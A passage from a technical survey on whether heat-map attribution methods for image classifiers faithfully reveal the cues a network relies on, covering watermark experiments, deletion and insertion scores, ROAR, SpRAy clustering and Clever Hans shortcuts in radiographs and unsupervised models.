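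Researchers have suggested several changes to the check. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients pass if the comparison includes signs. Zheng and colleagues list proposals to vary the task and to reduce noise by sampling. Binder and colleagues suggest comparing only the parts of a picture to which the unscrambled layers respond, and leaving out relevance that travels through skip connections. They acknowledge that such a check would be hard to define formally or would have to be adapted to each type of network. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still used guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails.

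Even a repaired check would not settle whether the classifier relied on the copyright tag, because a method's maps could change completely when the weights change and still favour bright letters in every trained network.

### A watermark that the network did or did not learn

To test this possibility, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, controlled whether a network could learn from a mark. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and laid a pale, translucent logo with some text over the upper part of some pictures. In the "tied" version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the mark. In the "balanced" version, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the animal. The third version had no marks.

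For each version, they trained small convolutional networks on five different splits of the pictures, with five random starts per split. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog picture gets a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat picture. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training pictures | Tested on tied marks | Tested on balanced marks | Tested without marks |
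|---|---|---|---|
| Tied marks | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced marks | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No marks | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The tied networks used the mark. They did best when the mark appeared with the same animal as in training, and lost 13 points when it did not. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test picture, one with the mark and one without, and computed heat maps of both. They divided the average attribution per pixel in the marked area by the average for the whole picture. The mark covers about 12% of the pixels, so a ratio of 2 means the marked area received about 24% of the attribution. If maps mainly reflect what a network has learned, the tied networks should have much higher ratios than the balanced ones.

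The next table gives the values for marked pictures, averaged over cats and dogs. Gradient SHAP is related to integrated gradients and uses random sampling. The αβ-rule uses the common setting α = 2 and β = 1.

| Method | Tied networks | Balanced networks | Networks that never saw the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
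| LRP, ε-rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge detector, no network | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Without the mark, the same area had values between 1.0 and 1.2. The mark therefore stood out on the maps whether or not the network had learned to use it, and the edge detector highlighted it about as strongly as most of the methods did. The results were similar when the researchers put the mark in a different place in each picture.

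The presence of the mark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these values, depending on the method. Whether the training marks were tied or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow visual prominence, meaning how much a structure stands out through brightness or sharp edges.

The figure of 2% to 3% understates the effect of learning on the marked pictures, because the calculation also includes the unmarked pictures, where the tied and balanced networks had almost the same values. On marked pictures, the αβ-rule gave the area 2.0 times the average attribution in tied networks and 1.7 times in balanced ones, so the excess over an ordinary area was about 45% larger in the tied networks. Clark and colleagues describe this rule as an exception because the difference was visible in its results. But someone with one network and one map would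 not see that difference, because they have no other map to compare it with and a value of 1.7 looks much like 2.0.

### Inverted colours and changes in lightness

The researchers repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for the brightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and new networks performed about as well as before. The tied networks again depended on the mark, with an AUROC of 92% on tied marks and 78% on balanced ones. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, adding the mark lowered the attribution of the marked area. Integrated gradients gave the same result for tied and balanced networks. Only deconvolution and the αβ-rule still highlighted the mark in tied networks.

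This is a more serious failure than highlighting a harmless mark, because someone looking for unsuspected cues could miss one that had a large effect. Pale pixels now had values near 0, which probably hid the mark just as such values had hidden the black parts of the killer whale. With integrated gradients, a different baseline might have made the mark visible again, but the user would have to know to check the pale areas.

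In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the version that tied lightness to class, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The networks depended heavily on this cue. Their AUROC was 96.8% on pictures altered the same way, but 64.3% when dark and bright pictures were equally common in both classes.

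These networks received each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue, which let the researchers measure the share of attribution given to lightness. For every method except deconvolution, that share was larger in brighter pictures and smaller in darker ones, regardless of training. Darkness was as useful as brightness for identifying the class in the tied networks, so a map of learned cues should have attributed more to lightness in both kinds of picture. Deconvolution showed this increase in the tied networks and no noticeable difference in the others. Learning again had some effect on the αβ-rule's maps, because the gap between dark and bright pictures was wider in the tied networks.

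### How far the watermark result reaches

Clark and colleagues did not test the gradient map or Grad-CAM, the two methods that most clearly passed the scrambling check, so their results may not apply to those methods. They used small networks with three convolutional layers and kept each method's default settings. They compared the mark's brightness on the map with the average for the whole picture, not with the brightness of the cat or dog, which may have been even brighter than the mark on many maps.

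The watermark study took absolute values before measuring the maps, which may have hidden an important difference between the tied and balanced networks. A tied network should treat the mark as evidence for "dog", so its attributions there might be mostly positive on a map for that class. In a balanced network, positive and negative values might be mixed. In the scrambling check, the signs of integrated gradients were what distinguished a trained network from a random one, so taking absolute values may have discarded the most useful part of some maps.

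High attribution to the mark may also be correct for the networks trained without it. Their AUROC fell from 89.8% without marks to 87.1% with balanced marks and 84.7% with tied ones. Each marked test set had marks on half of its pictures, so if the mark had only covered up useful detail, the two falls should have been about equal. The larger fall with tied marks suggests that the unfamiliar mark pushed scores towards "cat", which would lower AUROC most when dogs were more likely to have the mark. If so, the mark affected the output even though the networks had not learned it as a cue, and a good map should highlight it.

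The balanced networks are harder to explain in this way. Marks hardly affected their AUROC, yet the marked area still received about 1.7 times the average attribution with most methods. The networks may have used the mark as a suppressor, subtracting its brightness from the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues had each test picture with and without the mark, but they report only AUROC, not how much adding the mark changed the class score, so we can't tell how much of the attribution was a false alarm. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did find false alarms with artificial hospital tags in 2022.

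The study still weakens one argument from the horse case, that LRP must be able to reveal learned cues because it highlighted a tag that was more common in horse pictures. A visually prominent tag might be bright on the map even if the classifier hadn't learned to use it. This doesn't affect the evidence from the edits, in which removing or adding the tag changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer. Visual prominence also doesn't easily explain why the deep network's map of the same photograph highlighted the horse and not the tag, although the two maps are not fully comparable. The VGG16 maps are more open to doubt because no edit test supports them. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that these maps might highlight the tag even if the network had never learned to associate it with horses.

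## Testing the highlighted pixels by removing them

An edit test can show whether a network relies on a mark, but someone first has to choose the mark. A heat map can automate that choice because it ranks all the pixels. If the map is faithful, its high values fall on the pixels the model relies on, so destroying the brightest pixels should lower the class score faster than destroying others. Most numerical measures of faithfulness use this idea.

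### Region perturbation

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned the idea into a procedure for photographs:

1. Divide the picture into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by their values on the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked square with random colours and record the class score.
3. Do the same to the next square, leave the earlier ones destroyed, and continue for 100 steps, which destroys 15.7% of the picture.
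4. Average the fall in the score over all the steps and all the pictures.
5. Repeat the test with the squares in random order and compare the two averages.

If f(x₀) is the score for the intact picture and f(xₖ) is the score after *k* of L steps, the average fall for one picture is

(1/(L + 1)) × Σₖ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)), with *k* running from 0 to L

In this invented example, a photograph of a boat is divided into five regions, and the classifier gives "boat" a probability of 0.90.

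| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| In random order | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The average fall is 0.625 in the map's order and 0.45 in random order, so the map did better than chance.

Samek and colleagues compared gradient maps, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on 5,040 pictures from each of three collections. On all three, the classifier's score fell most on average when squares were removed in the order given by LRP, followed by deconvolution. On one collection of scenes, the order given by gradient maps lowered the score less than a random order did. The researchers attribute this partly to the network having been trained on a different collection, which made its gradients less meaningful on these pictures. The test also replaces whole squares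 with arbitrary colours, while a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change.

Random order is a weak baseline, because a ranking that started with the most prominent object would probably beat it in most photographs without any information about the network. Deconvolution can largely reproduce a picture's outlines, so its second place is weak evidence that it shows what a network relies on. An edge detector would have been a useful additional control.

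### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced two related scores that researchers still use. For the deletion score, they set pixels to zero in the map's order until the whole picture is blank, plot the class probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve, where smaller is better. In the invented example, the area is 0.24 for the map and 0.45 for random order. For the insertion score, they start with a heavily blurred copy and restore the original pixels in the map's order, so a larger area is better.

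The deletion and restoration tests replace missing pixels differently because each kind of replacement can mislead a classifier. If an oval patch is restored on a plain background, the classifier may label it a balloon. A blurred background avoids such sharp outlines. Blurring works poorly for deletion, though, because a good classifier can often use the surroundings to compensate for a small blurred area.

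Petsiuk and colleagues used the scores to test their own method, which covers random parts of a picture thousands of times and gives high values to pixels that were visible when the class probability was high. On one network, the method scored 0.108 on deletion, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.677. However, the method measures the importance of parts of the picture by blacking them out, much as the deletion test does, so it probably has an advantage on that test.

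The two scores can also rank maps differently. In *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), finer maps improved deletion scores and coarser maps improved insertion scores. The paper describes deletion as preferable because its first steps stay close to the real photograph, while insertion starts far from it.

Two studies show why a random control matters. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) tested a classifier of hand signs, and *BarkNet-Lite* (Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) tested one that identifies trees by their bark. Both used 200 pictures and compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each cell of a feature map separately.

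| Classifier and ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand signs, random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Bark, random | 0.342 | 0.354 |
| Bark, Grad-CAM++ | 0.306 | 0.454 |
| Bark, Grad-CAM | 0.298 | 0.476 |

A random ranking achieves an insertion score of 0.605 for hand signs, but for bark the same score would have been far better than either map's. Ali and colleagues therefore warn that the areas are meaningful only in comparison with the control. They attribute the small gap between Grad-CAM and random order for bark to the evidence being spread across the whole trunk.

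The sharper map was less faithful in both studies. Grad-CAM++ marked small patches on the fingers, while Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and a little beyond. When Ahmed and Syfullah left only the highlighted area visible, the classifier's confidence fell by an average of 97% with Grad-CAM++ and 54% with Grad-CAM. They conclude that the classifier used the whole hand. Part of this difference could arise because the smaller patch leaves less of the picture visible, but Grad-CAM also had better deletion and insertion scores. The evidence from bark is weaker, because the deletion scores of the two maps differ by only 0.008, and Grad-CAM's score had a standard deviation of 0.154 between pictures.

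A random control can also be too easy because it scatters its holes, while Grad-CAM removes a solid patch. Moving the same patch to a random place in the picture would be a stricter comparison. Another option is to rank pixels by a visual property alone, as Tongloy and Jomtarak did with a simulated optical classifier. They replaced the top 5% of pixels with the picture's average colour and measured accuracy on 300 pictures, which started at 73.0%:

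| Ranking | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|
| Random | 70.6% |
| Plain gradient | 65.0% |
| Contrast with the average colour, no model | 55.0% |
| Gradient times input | 9.0% |

The plain gradient beat random order but did worse than a ranking that ignored the classifier. Gradient times input did far better than both, so its success can't come from contrast alone. But it had an advantage because the test replaced each pixel with the neutral value that the method treats as zero. Tongloy and Jomtarak acknowledge that this makes the test close to their own method's definition.

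### Pictures with holes

The main objection to all these tests is that a photograph with thousands of pixels missing is unlike anything in the training set. The score may fall because the classifier handles such pictures badly, even if the missing pixels were unimportant.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained most of the information needed to classify the pictures, and most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar damage.

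Comparing removal in the map's order with removal in a random order solves only part of this problem. Both damage the picture, but they leave holes of different shapes, and some shapes may affect the network's output more than others. Removing a small region and filling the gap with plausible content reduces the risk. So does adding the suspected cue to another picture, as in the test that put the copyright tag on a picture of a sports car.

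### Removing, retraining and testing again

Hooker and colleagues proposed a method called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test picture with the original network.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training pictures and measure its accuracy on the damaged test pictures.
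4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, and train five networks each time.

A larger fall in accuracy is supposed to indicate a better map. The new networks were trained on images with pixels removed, so the removal itself should no longer cause errors.

Hooker and colleagues applied this test to three image collections and compared the methods with random order and an edge detector. The table shows the results for Food 101, a collection of food photographs. The network reached 84.5% accuracy on it with nothing removed. The three SmoothGrad and VarGrad rows are based on plain gradients.

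| Ranking | Accuracy, 50% removed | Accuracy, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 78.9% | 69.6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 77.3% | 75.7% |
| Gradient | 83.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 64.8% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 67.4% | 15.7% |

Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest hardly reduced the new networks' accuracy. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation also did worse than ranking the pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. They use the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging and VarGrad takes the variance. If a pixel's gradient is +3 in one copy and −3 in another, SmoothGrad gives it 0 and the other two give it 9.

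The results were poor partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed values, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient came last even though it had a large effect. When they squared the values of single maps before ranking, the basic methods did slightly better than random order.

The shape of the removed areas probably matters too. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels, which a new network can partly infer from their neighbours. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. This bias may have helped Grad-CAM, which was among the best methods in a ROAR test on small photographs in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). Integrated gradients did poorly in the same test.

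The positions of the removed pixels sometimes reveal the label. Tongloy and Jomtarak removed the pixels that counted most for the correct class and retrained their classifier. Its accuracy was 66.2% with a tenth of the pixels removed and 70.0% with seven tenths removed. They then gave a simple linear classifier only the positions of the removed pixels, and it identified the class in 90–98% of cases. The retrained network could have learned to identify the class from these positions too, which makes ROAR unusable for maps computed for the correct class.

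A deeper objection is that ROAR tests a retrained network, while the map describes the original one. If the copyright tag were erased from every horse picture and the classifier retrained, it might learn to recognise those horses by their bodies and be just as accurate. ROAR would rate the tag as unimportant, although the original classifier relied on it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) makes the same objection in general terms.

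Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is different from the original, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original. They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were related to the label. When they removed the other 12 first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining. With retraining, it did not fall until they reached the four informative features. They count this as a success for ROAR, but that depends on what the test is meant to measure. All 16 features contained the same random noise, so the original model could use the 12 as suppressors to subtract it. The fall without retraining reflected the model's real reliance on them. ROAR instead measures whether the remaining features contain enough information to train a good model, which is closer to informativeness than to reliance.

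Someone looking for a Clever Hans predictor mainly needs to know what the original network relies on, so testing that network is more useful than testing a retrained one, even though the altered pictures are unfamiliar to it. Both approaches remain in use, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends either insertion and deletion or ROAR for checking maps of tissue images.

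### Cues that can replace each other

Removal can also miss a cue when another cue is enough on its own, as with the hull-or-water classifier. Suppose a classifier computes

f = max(tag, horse)

and a photograph contains both, so that each equals 1. Removing either one leaves f at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0.

Deletion curves remove cues cumulatively, so they eventually show the fall, but they can still rank maps badly. If the picture also contains grass, which the classifier ignores, three possible rankings give these results:

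| Order | f during deletion | f during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, horse, grass | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Tag, grass, horse | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Grass, tag, horse | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Deletion gives the second and third rankings the same score, even though the second starts with a sufficient cue and the third starts with grass. Insertion distinguishes them, but it doesn't show whether a map highlights both cues or only one. This is a good reason to run both tests. When there are only a few suspected cues, testing every combination is better still. For the tag and the horse, that takes four pictures: one with both, one with only the tag, one with only the horse and one with neither.

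ROAR has the same weakness. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed. They remove increasing shares of the picture partly to detect this sudden fall.

### Planted features

Researchers can check a map against a known answer if they build the data so that a classifier has to use a particular feature. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained networks for which they expected some features to matter more than others, and found that certain methods were more likely to highlight unimportant ones. Zhou and colleagues object that a network can ignore a planted feature if something else in the picture predicts the label equally well. They found this problem in another benchmark, in which dogs and birds each had their own kind of background. A network trained on those pictures did well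 with the animal alone, the background alone or both, so a correct map need not highlight only the background.

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly labeling photographs of two similar bird species, which made the original pictures useless for predicting the label. In every picture with one of the labels, they then altered an area by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. A network that ignored the alteration could only guess, so one with high accuracy had to use it. More generally, if each picture keeps its true label with a probability of 80% and otherwise gets the other one, a network that ignores the alteration can't be expected to exceed 80% accuracy.

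They trained 100 networks with random labels, and 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For those 70, they measured the share of each map's total absolute attribution that fell within the area where the alteration could appear. They measured the same area in unaltered pictures too, because a network can use the absence of the alteration as evidence. A perfect map would score close to 100%.

The five methods were gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. LIME hides parts of a picture and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. None of the methods consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the area. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the area covered 40% of the picture. An even spread of attribution would have scored 40%.

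The maps often did better when the evidence was a watermark than when it was the absence of one. Zhou and colleagues also measured maps at different stages of training. As accuracy rose, the networks must have relied more on the alteration, but only SHAP maps of watermarks showed a consistent increase. SHAP also worked better for larger watermarks, although people need the most help with marks they could easily overlook.

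Some of the attribution outside the area may have been correct. A network might detect an unusually bright area by comparing it with its surroundings, just as the boat classifier subtracted the brightness of the sky. This explanation is less convincing for watermarks, which a network can recognise by their shape. The study did not include LRP or integrated gradients, so it does not show how well they would have done.

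*AttributionLab* (2023) makes the whole test synthetic, so the correct answer is known. The paper describes its setting as one that may seem primitive compared with real photographs and networks, but offers it as a laboratory check to run before using a method in practice.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before using heat maps on a real classifier. Researchers first train another classifier that has to use a known feature and check that the maps highlight it. For the VGG16 horse maps, they could randomly give photographs one of two labels and add a small corner tag to every picture with the first label. LRP should then highlight the tag. They could also train a second network with the tag spread evenly over both labels, to see whether LRP highlights the tag even when it doesn't help predict the label. Adding and removing the tag in the second network's test pictures would show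 whether its predictions depend on the tag.

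## Searching for a cue that nobody suspects

An edit test starts from a cue that someone already suspects. Nobody suspected the copyright tag in 2016 until a heat map drew attention to it. Heat maps can reveal an unsuspected cue again if it is common. If a fifth of the pictures in a class contain the cue, ten maps chosen at random have an 89% chance of including at least one of those pictures. If only one picture in a hundred contains it, the chance falls to 10%. Raising it to 95% takes about 300 maps, and few people will look closely at that many for each of 1,000 classes.

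### Grouping the heat maps of a class

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced a partly automatic search in 2019, called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It sorts all the maps of a class into groups of similar ones, so that a person only has to look at a few from each group:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of the class.
2. Shrink each map to 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance within each cell. Every map is then a list of 400 numbers, whatever the shape of the photograph.
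3. Link each map to its nearest neighbours, the maps with the most similar numbers. The number of neighbours is the logarithm of the number of pictures, or about six for 300 pictures.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of the network of links. These are numbers that depend on how many separate groups the links form.
5. Sort the eigenvalues from low to high and look for a sudden jump, called an eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups.
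6. Assign the maps to groups and inspect the maps and photographs in each.

The fourth step uses a table W, with a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and a table D, which holds the number of links of each map. Their difference is the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. If each map *i* gets a number vᵢ, then

vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over all links

Suppose the maps form two groups with no link between them. Assigning 1 to every map in one group and 0 to every map in the other still gives a sum of 0, because no link joins a 1 to a 0. Each isolated group therefore produces one eigenvalue of 0.

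For example, suppose five maps form two separate groups, one of three maps that are all linked to each other and one of two linked maps. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. If one stray link joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one zero remains, but the largest jump still comes after the second eigenvalue, so the two groups are still recognisable. Real maps nearly always have stray links, so SpRAy looks for a jump instead of counting zeros. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version of L that adjusts for the number of links, to compare classes of different sizes.

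### Four ways to recognise a horse

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and the fourth. The researchers identified four strategies from the groups:

- a horse with a rider
- the tag in portrait-format pictures
- wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding event
- the tag in landscape-format pictures

The tag appears in two groups, probably because it lands in different cells when SpRAy squeezes tall and wide pictures into the same square. SpRAy compares only where the relevance lies, so it can't detect that two groups involve the same object. A person still has to look at the pictures and work out what each group has in common, so Lapuschkin and colleagues' statement that SpRAy summarises the strategies "without any human interaction" is true only of the grouping.

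They also applied the grouping to the photographs themselves. It sorted them by colour and layout but did not separate the tagged ones. The deep network's horse maps formed a single group. So the separate groups for the tag came from the Fisher vector classifier's maps, not simply from the photographs. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 cells gave similar results.

When the researchers ranked the 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, where a low value indicates well-separated groups, horses came first for this classifier and boats second, with a clear gap before the next class. Someone who knew nothing about the tag would therefore have had a good reason to start with horses. But the researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual maps, so the horse result only confirmed that SpRAy could find it too.

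### The padding around aeroplanes

In the deep network, SpRAy found a problem with the aeroplane class that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected the network's maps for all 20 classes by hand. The eigenvalues for that class had unusually large gaps between them, and in one small group of maps the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture.

The cause was the way the software prepared the photographs. The network only accepts square pictures, so the software shrank each photograph, repeated the pixels at its border to make it square, and then cut out the centre. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels shrinks to 256 by 192, and after the cut about 17 rows of padding remain above it and 17 below, together 15% of the height. In a photograph of an aeroplane in the air, these rows are plain blue. The network had learned to treat smooth strips at the top and bottom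 as evidence of an aeroplane.

The deep network's outside-inside relevance ratio for aeroplanes was very low, so it did not reveal this. The researchers concluded from the ratio that the network used the padding regularly but did not mainly depend on it.

They then tested the cue by changing the padding and recording the aeroplane score:

| Replacement for the repeated border pixels | Average effect on aeroplane pictures |
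|---|---|
| Random noise | Largest fall in score |
| One random colour | Smaller fall than with noise |
| No padding, only the central square of the photograph | Smaller fall than with a random colour |
| Sky blue | Smaller fall than with the central square |

Random noise might lower any score because it is unlike anything in the training pictures. The researchers also applied the same changes to about 4,700 pictures without aeroplanes. Sky-blue padding raised the aeroplane score, while noise and mirrored image content lowered it. These results are more convincing because damage to the picture can't easily explain a rise. Padding at the top and bottom had more effect than padding at the sides, which fits the heat maps.

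This evidence covers thousands of pictures, compared with three edited pictures in the horse case. But it consists of average changes in the score, so it does not show how often the padding determined whether the network detected an aeroplane.

### From 20 classes to 1,000

Reading the eigenvalues of each class by hand is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaced this step with a separability score. The score compares the distances between groups of maps with the spread within each group, and averages the result over several ways of dividing the maps. A class whose maps form tight groups that are far apart gets a high score and is inspected first.

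They first tried the score on handwritten digits. For each digit, they coloured 20% of its pictures and trained a network on the whole collection. They then coloured every test picture to see which networks depended on the colour. The score was high for five networks that clearly did, those for 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9. It missed the cue in the network for 8, where it was close to zero even though that network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8. The score was also high for the digit 1, where colour caused comparatively little confusion.

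On ImageNet, they inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random for likely spurious cues. Among the top 20, the score was a good guide to which classes had such cues. In the other two sets it was hardly better than guessing, and some of the lowest-scoring classes had such cues too. They judged which cues were spurious from the class descriptions and, as they acknowledge, their "subjective human understanding" of the pictures.

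The search turned up many oddities:

- Some pictures of garbage trucks had a watermark in the lower left corner.
- Some cartons had Chinese characters across the middle.
- Many stoles hung on mannequins, and the maps highlighted the mannequins' heads.
- The laptop class, which had the highest score, contained a large group of almost identical pictures.

A high score can also come from something harmless. For swimming trunks, the two groups that contributed most to the score were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and the third showed a questionable cue, men's bare chests. The groups for this class separated best when the researchers used relevance from a layer inside the network instead of from the pixels. A pixel map changes whenever the chest moves, but units in that layer can respond to a chest in many positions and sizes. This extends the search to cues that appear in different places,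 but a person has to judge every group.

Each suspected cue also needs to be tested by editing images. While working on repairing the network, Anders and colleagues added suspected cues to all the test pictures from 100 classes. Adding the pattern of jigsaw pieces from the "jigsaw puzzle" class made accuracy collapse. Adding the watermark from the garbage trucks had only a slight effect, although both cues had stood out in the heat maps. They call the watermark's slight effect surprising, because the garbage truck maps had formed a clearly separate group with high relevance on the watermark.

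They also ran an experiment that helps to explain why spurious cues are hard to find without heat maps. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplanes in a collection of small photographs, trained a network on the collection, and applied an existing method that looks for unusual pictures in the network's internal values. The method did hardly better than chance at finding the patched aeroplanes, but it worked perfectly when they instead put the patch on pictures of other objects and changed the labels to "airplane". A real aeroplane with a patch still produces internal values like those of other aeroplanes, so it does not stand out. The experiment shows a weakness of this method but not an advantage of SpRAy, which they did not run on these pictures.

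### Radiographs and models trained without labels

In medicine, combining data from different places can introduce an unsuspected cue. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect the disease in chest radiographs. The pictures of infected and uninfected people came from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. The networks were very accurate on pictures from the same collections that had been held back from training, but much less accurate on pictures from other hospitals. Heat maps highlighted, among other things, the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The fall in accuracy showed that something was wrong, and the maps suggested where to look for the cause.

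In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found a similar problem one step earlier, in the large models on which developers build such classifiers. These models learn from pictures without class labels and turn each picture into a list of features, which a developer then uses to train a small classifier. If the features mainly record a spurious cue, every classifier built on them may inherit it.

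They combined 2,597 older radiographs without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 from a GitHub collection that included people with and without the disease. They trained a classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images. Its class-balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on infected and uninfected people, was 88.6%. It classified all the older radiographs correctly. On the GitHub radiographs, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and 40% of the people without the disease got a positive result. These figures imply that it detected about 90% of the infections in that collection, so its main fault was false positives.

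Heat maps usually explain a class score, but PubMedCLIP has no classes. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore used BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. It divides the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each picture. For two radiographs of infected people, the similarity came from text that appeared in both. This analysis did not require disease labels or the source of each picture. But someone who knew the sources could have found the false alarms without a heat map, by measuring accuracy separately for each collection.

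Kauffmann and colleagues then examined three models trained on general photographs. In pictures of two garbage trucks, a model called CLIP relied on a logo in the lower left corner, while the other two, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the trucks. A classifier that used CLIP's features to distinguish eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5% accuracy when the researchers added the logo to every picture. The effect is clearer than the one Anders and colleagues measured with their watermark, although they used a different network and more classes. Kauffmann and colleagues note that earlier work had already reported logos on garbage trucks, so the discovery was not completely blind.

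For photographs of fish, all three models focused on people. When the researchers kept only pictures with people in them and balanced the classes, the accuracy of fish classifiers built on SimCLR fell from 82.2% to 78.6%, and of those built on Barlow Twins from 83.1% to 75.6%. The researchers did not edit these pictures, so some of the fall may have occurred because fish are harder to recognise when someone is holding them. An ordinary network trained with labels was generally steadier across such changes, so that difficulty is less likely to explain the whole fall.

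The cue can also have no particular location. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector for factory defects that adds up the squared pixel differences between a picture and pictures of good products. Its heat maps mostly marked the defects, with some relevance spread over the background. The researchers then split the relevance by frequency, which separates broad shapes from fine texture, and found that most of the background relevance came from the fine texture.

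Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the sum of squared pixel differences reaches 30. A defect of 100 pixels that each differ by 0.5 adds 100 × 0.25 = 25 to the sum, and background texture of 100,000 pixels that each differ by 0.01 adds 10. The total of 35 triggers the alarm, but if something smooths away the texture, the sum falls to 25 and the detector misses the same defect.

Something similar happened when Kauffmann and colleagues shrank the photographs with a better method, which removes fine texture. Picture quality improved, but the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. An ordinary heat map could show only a faint glow in the background, and people had to split it by frequency to find the cause.

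Kauffmann and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence of such effects in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in detectors of unusual pictures. It compared heat maps with hand-marked defects and found that every detector it tested relied on the wrong features in at least some cases.

### Planting cues to see whether maps reveal them

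These searches all found a cue, but searches that miss one usually go unrecorded. A fairer test is to plant a cue in the training pictures and see whether someone who doesn't know about it finds it. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2022 with three collections: radiographs of children's hands, from which the network estimates the stage of bone development; radiographs of arthritic knees; and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background, each tied to one class.

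To be sure which networks relied on a cue, they defined a spurious score. One takes pictures that do not contain the cue and that the network does not assign to the cue's class, adds the cue, and records the share that switch to that class:

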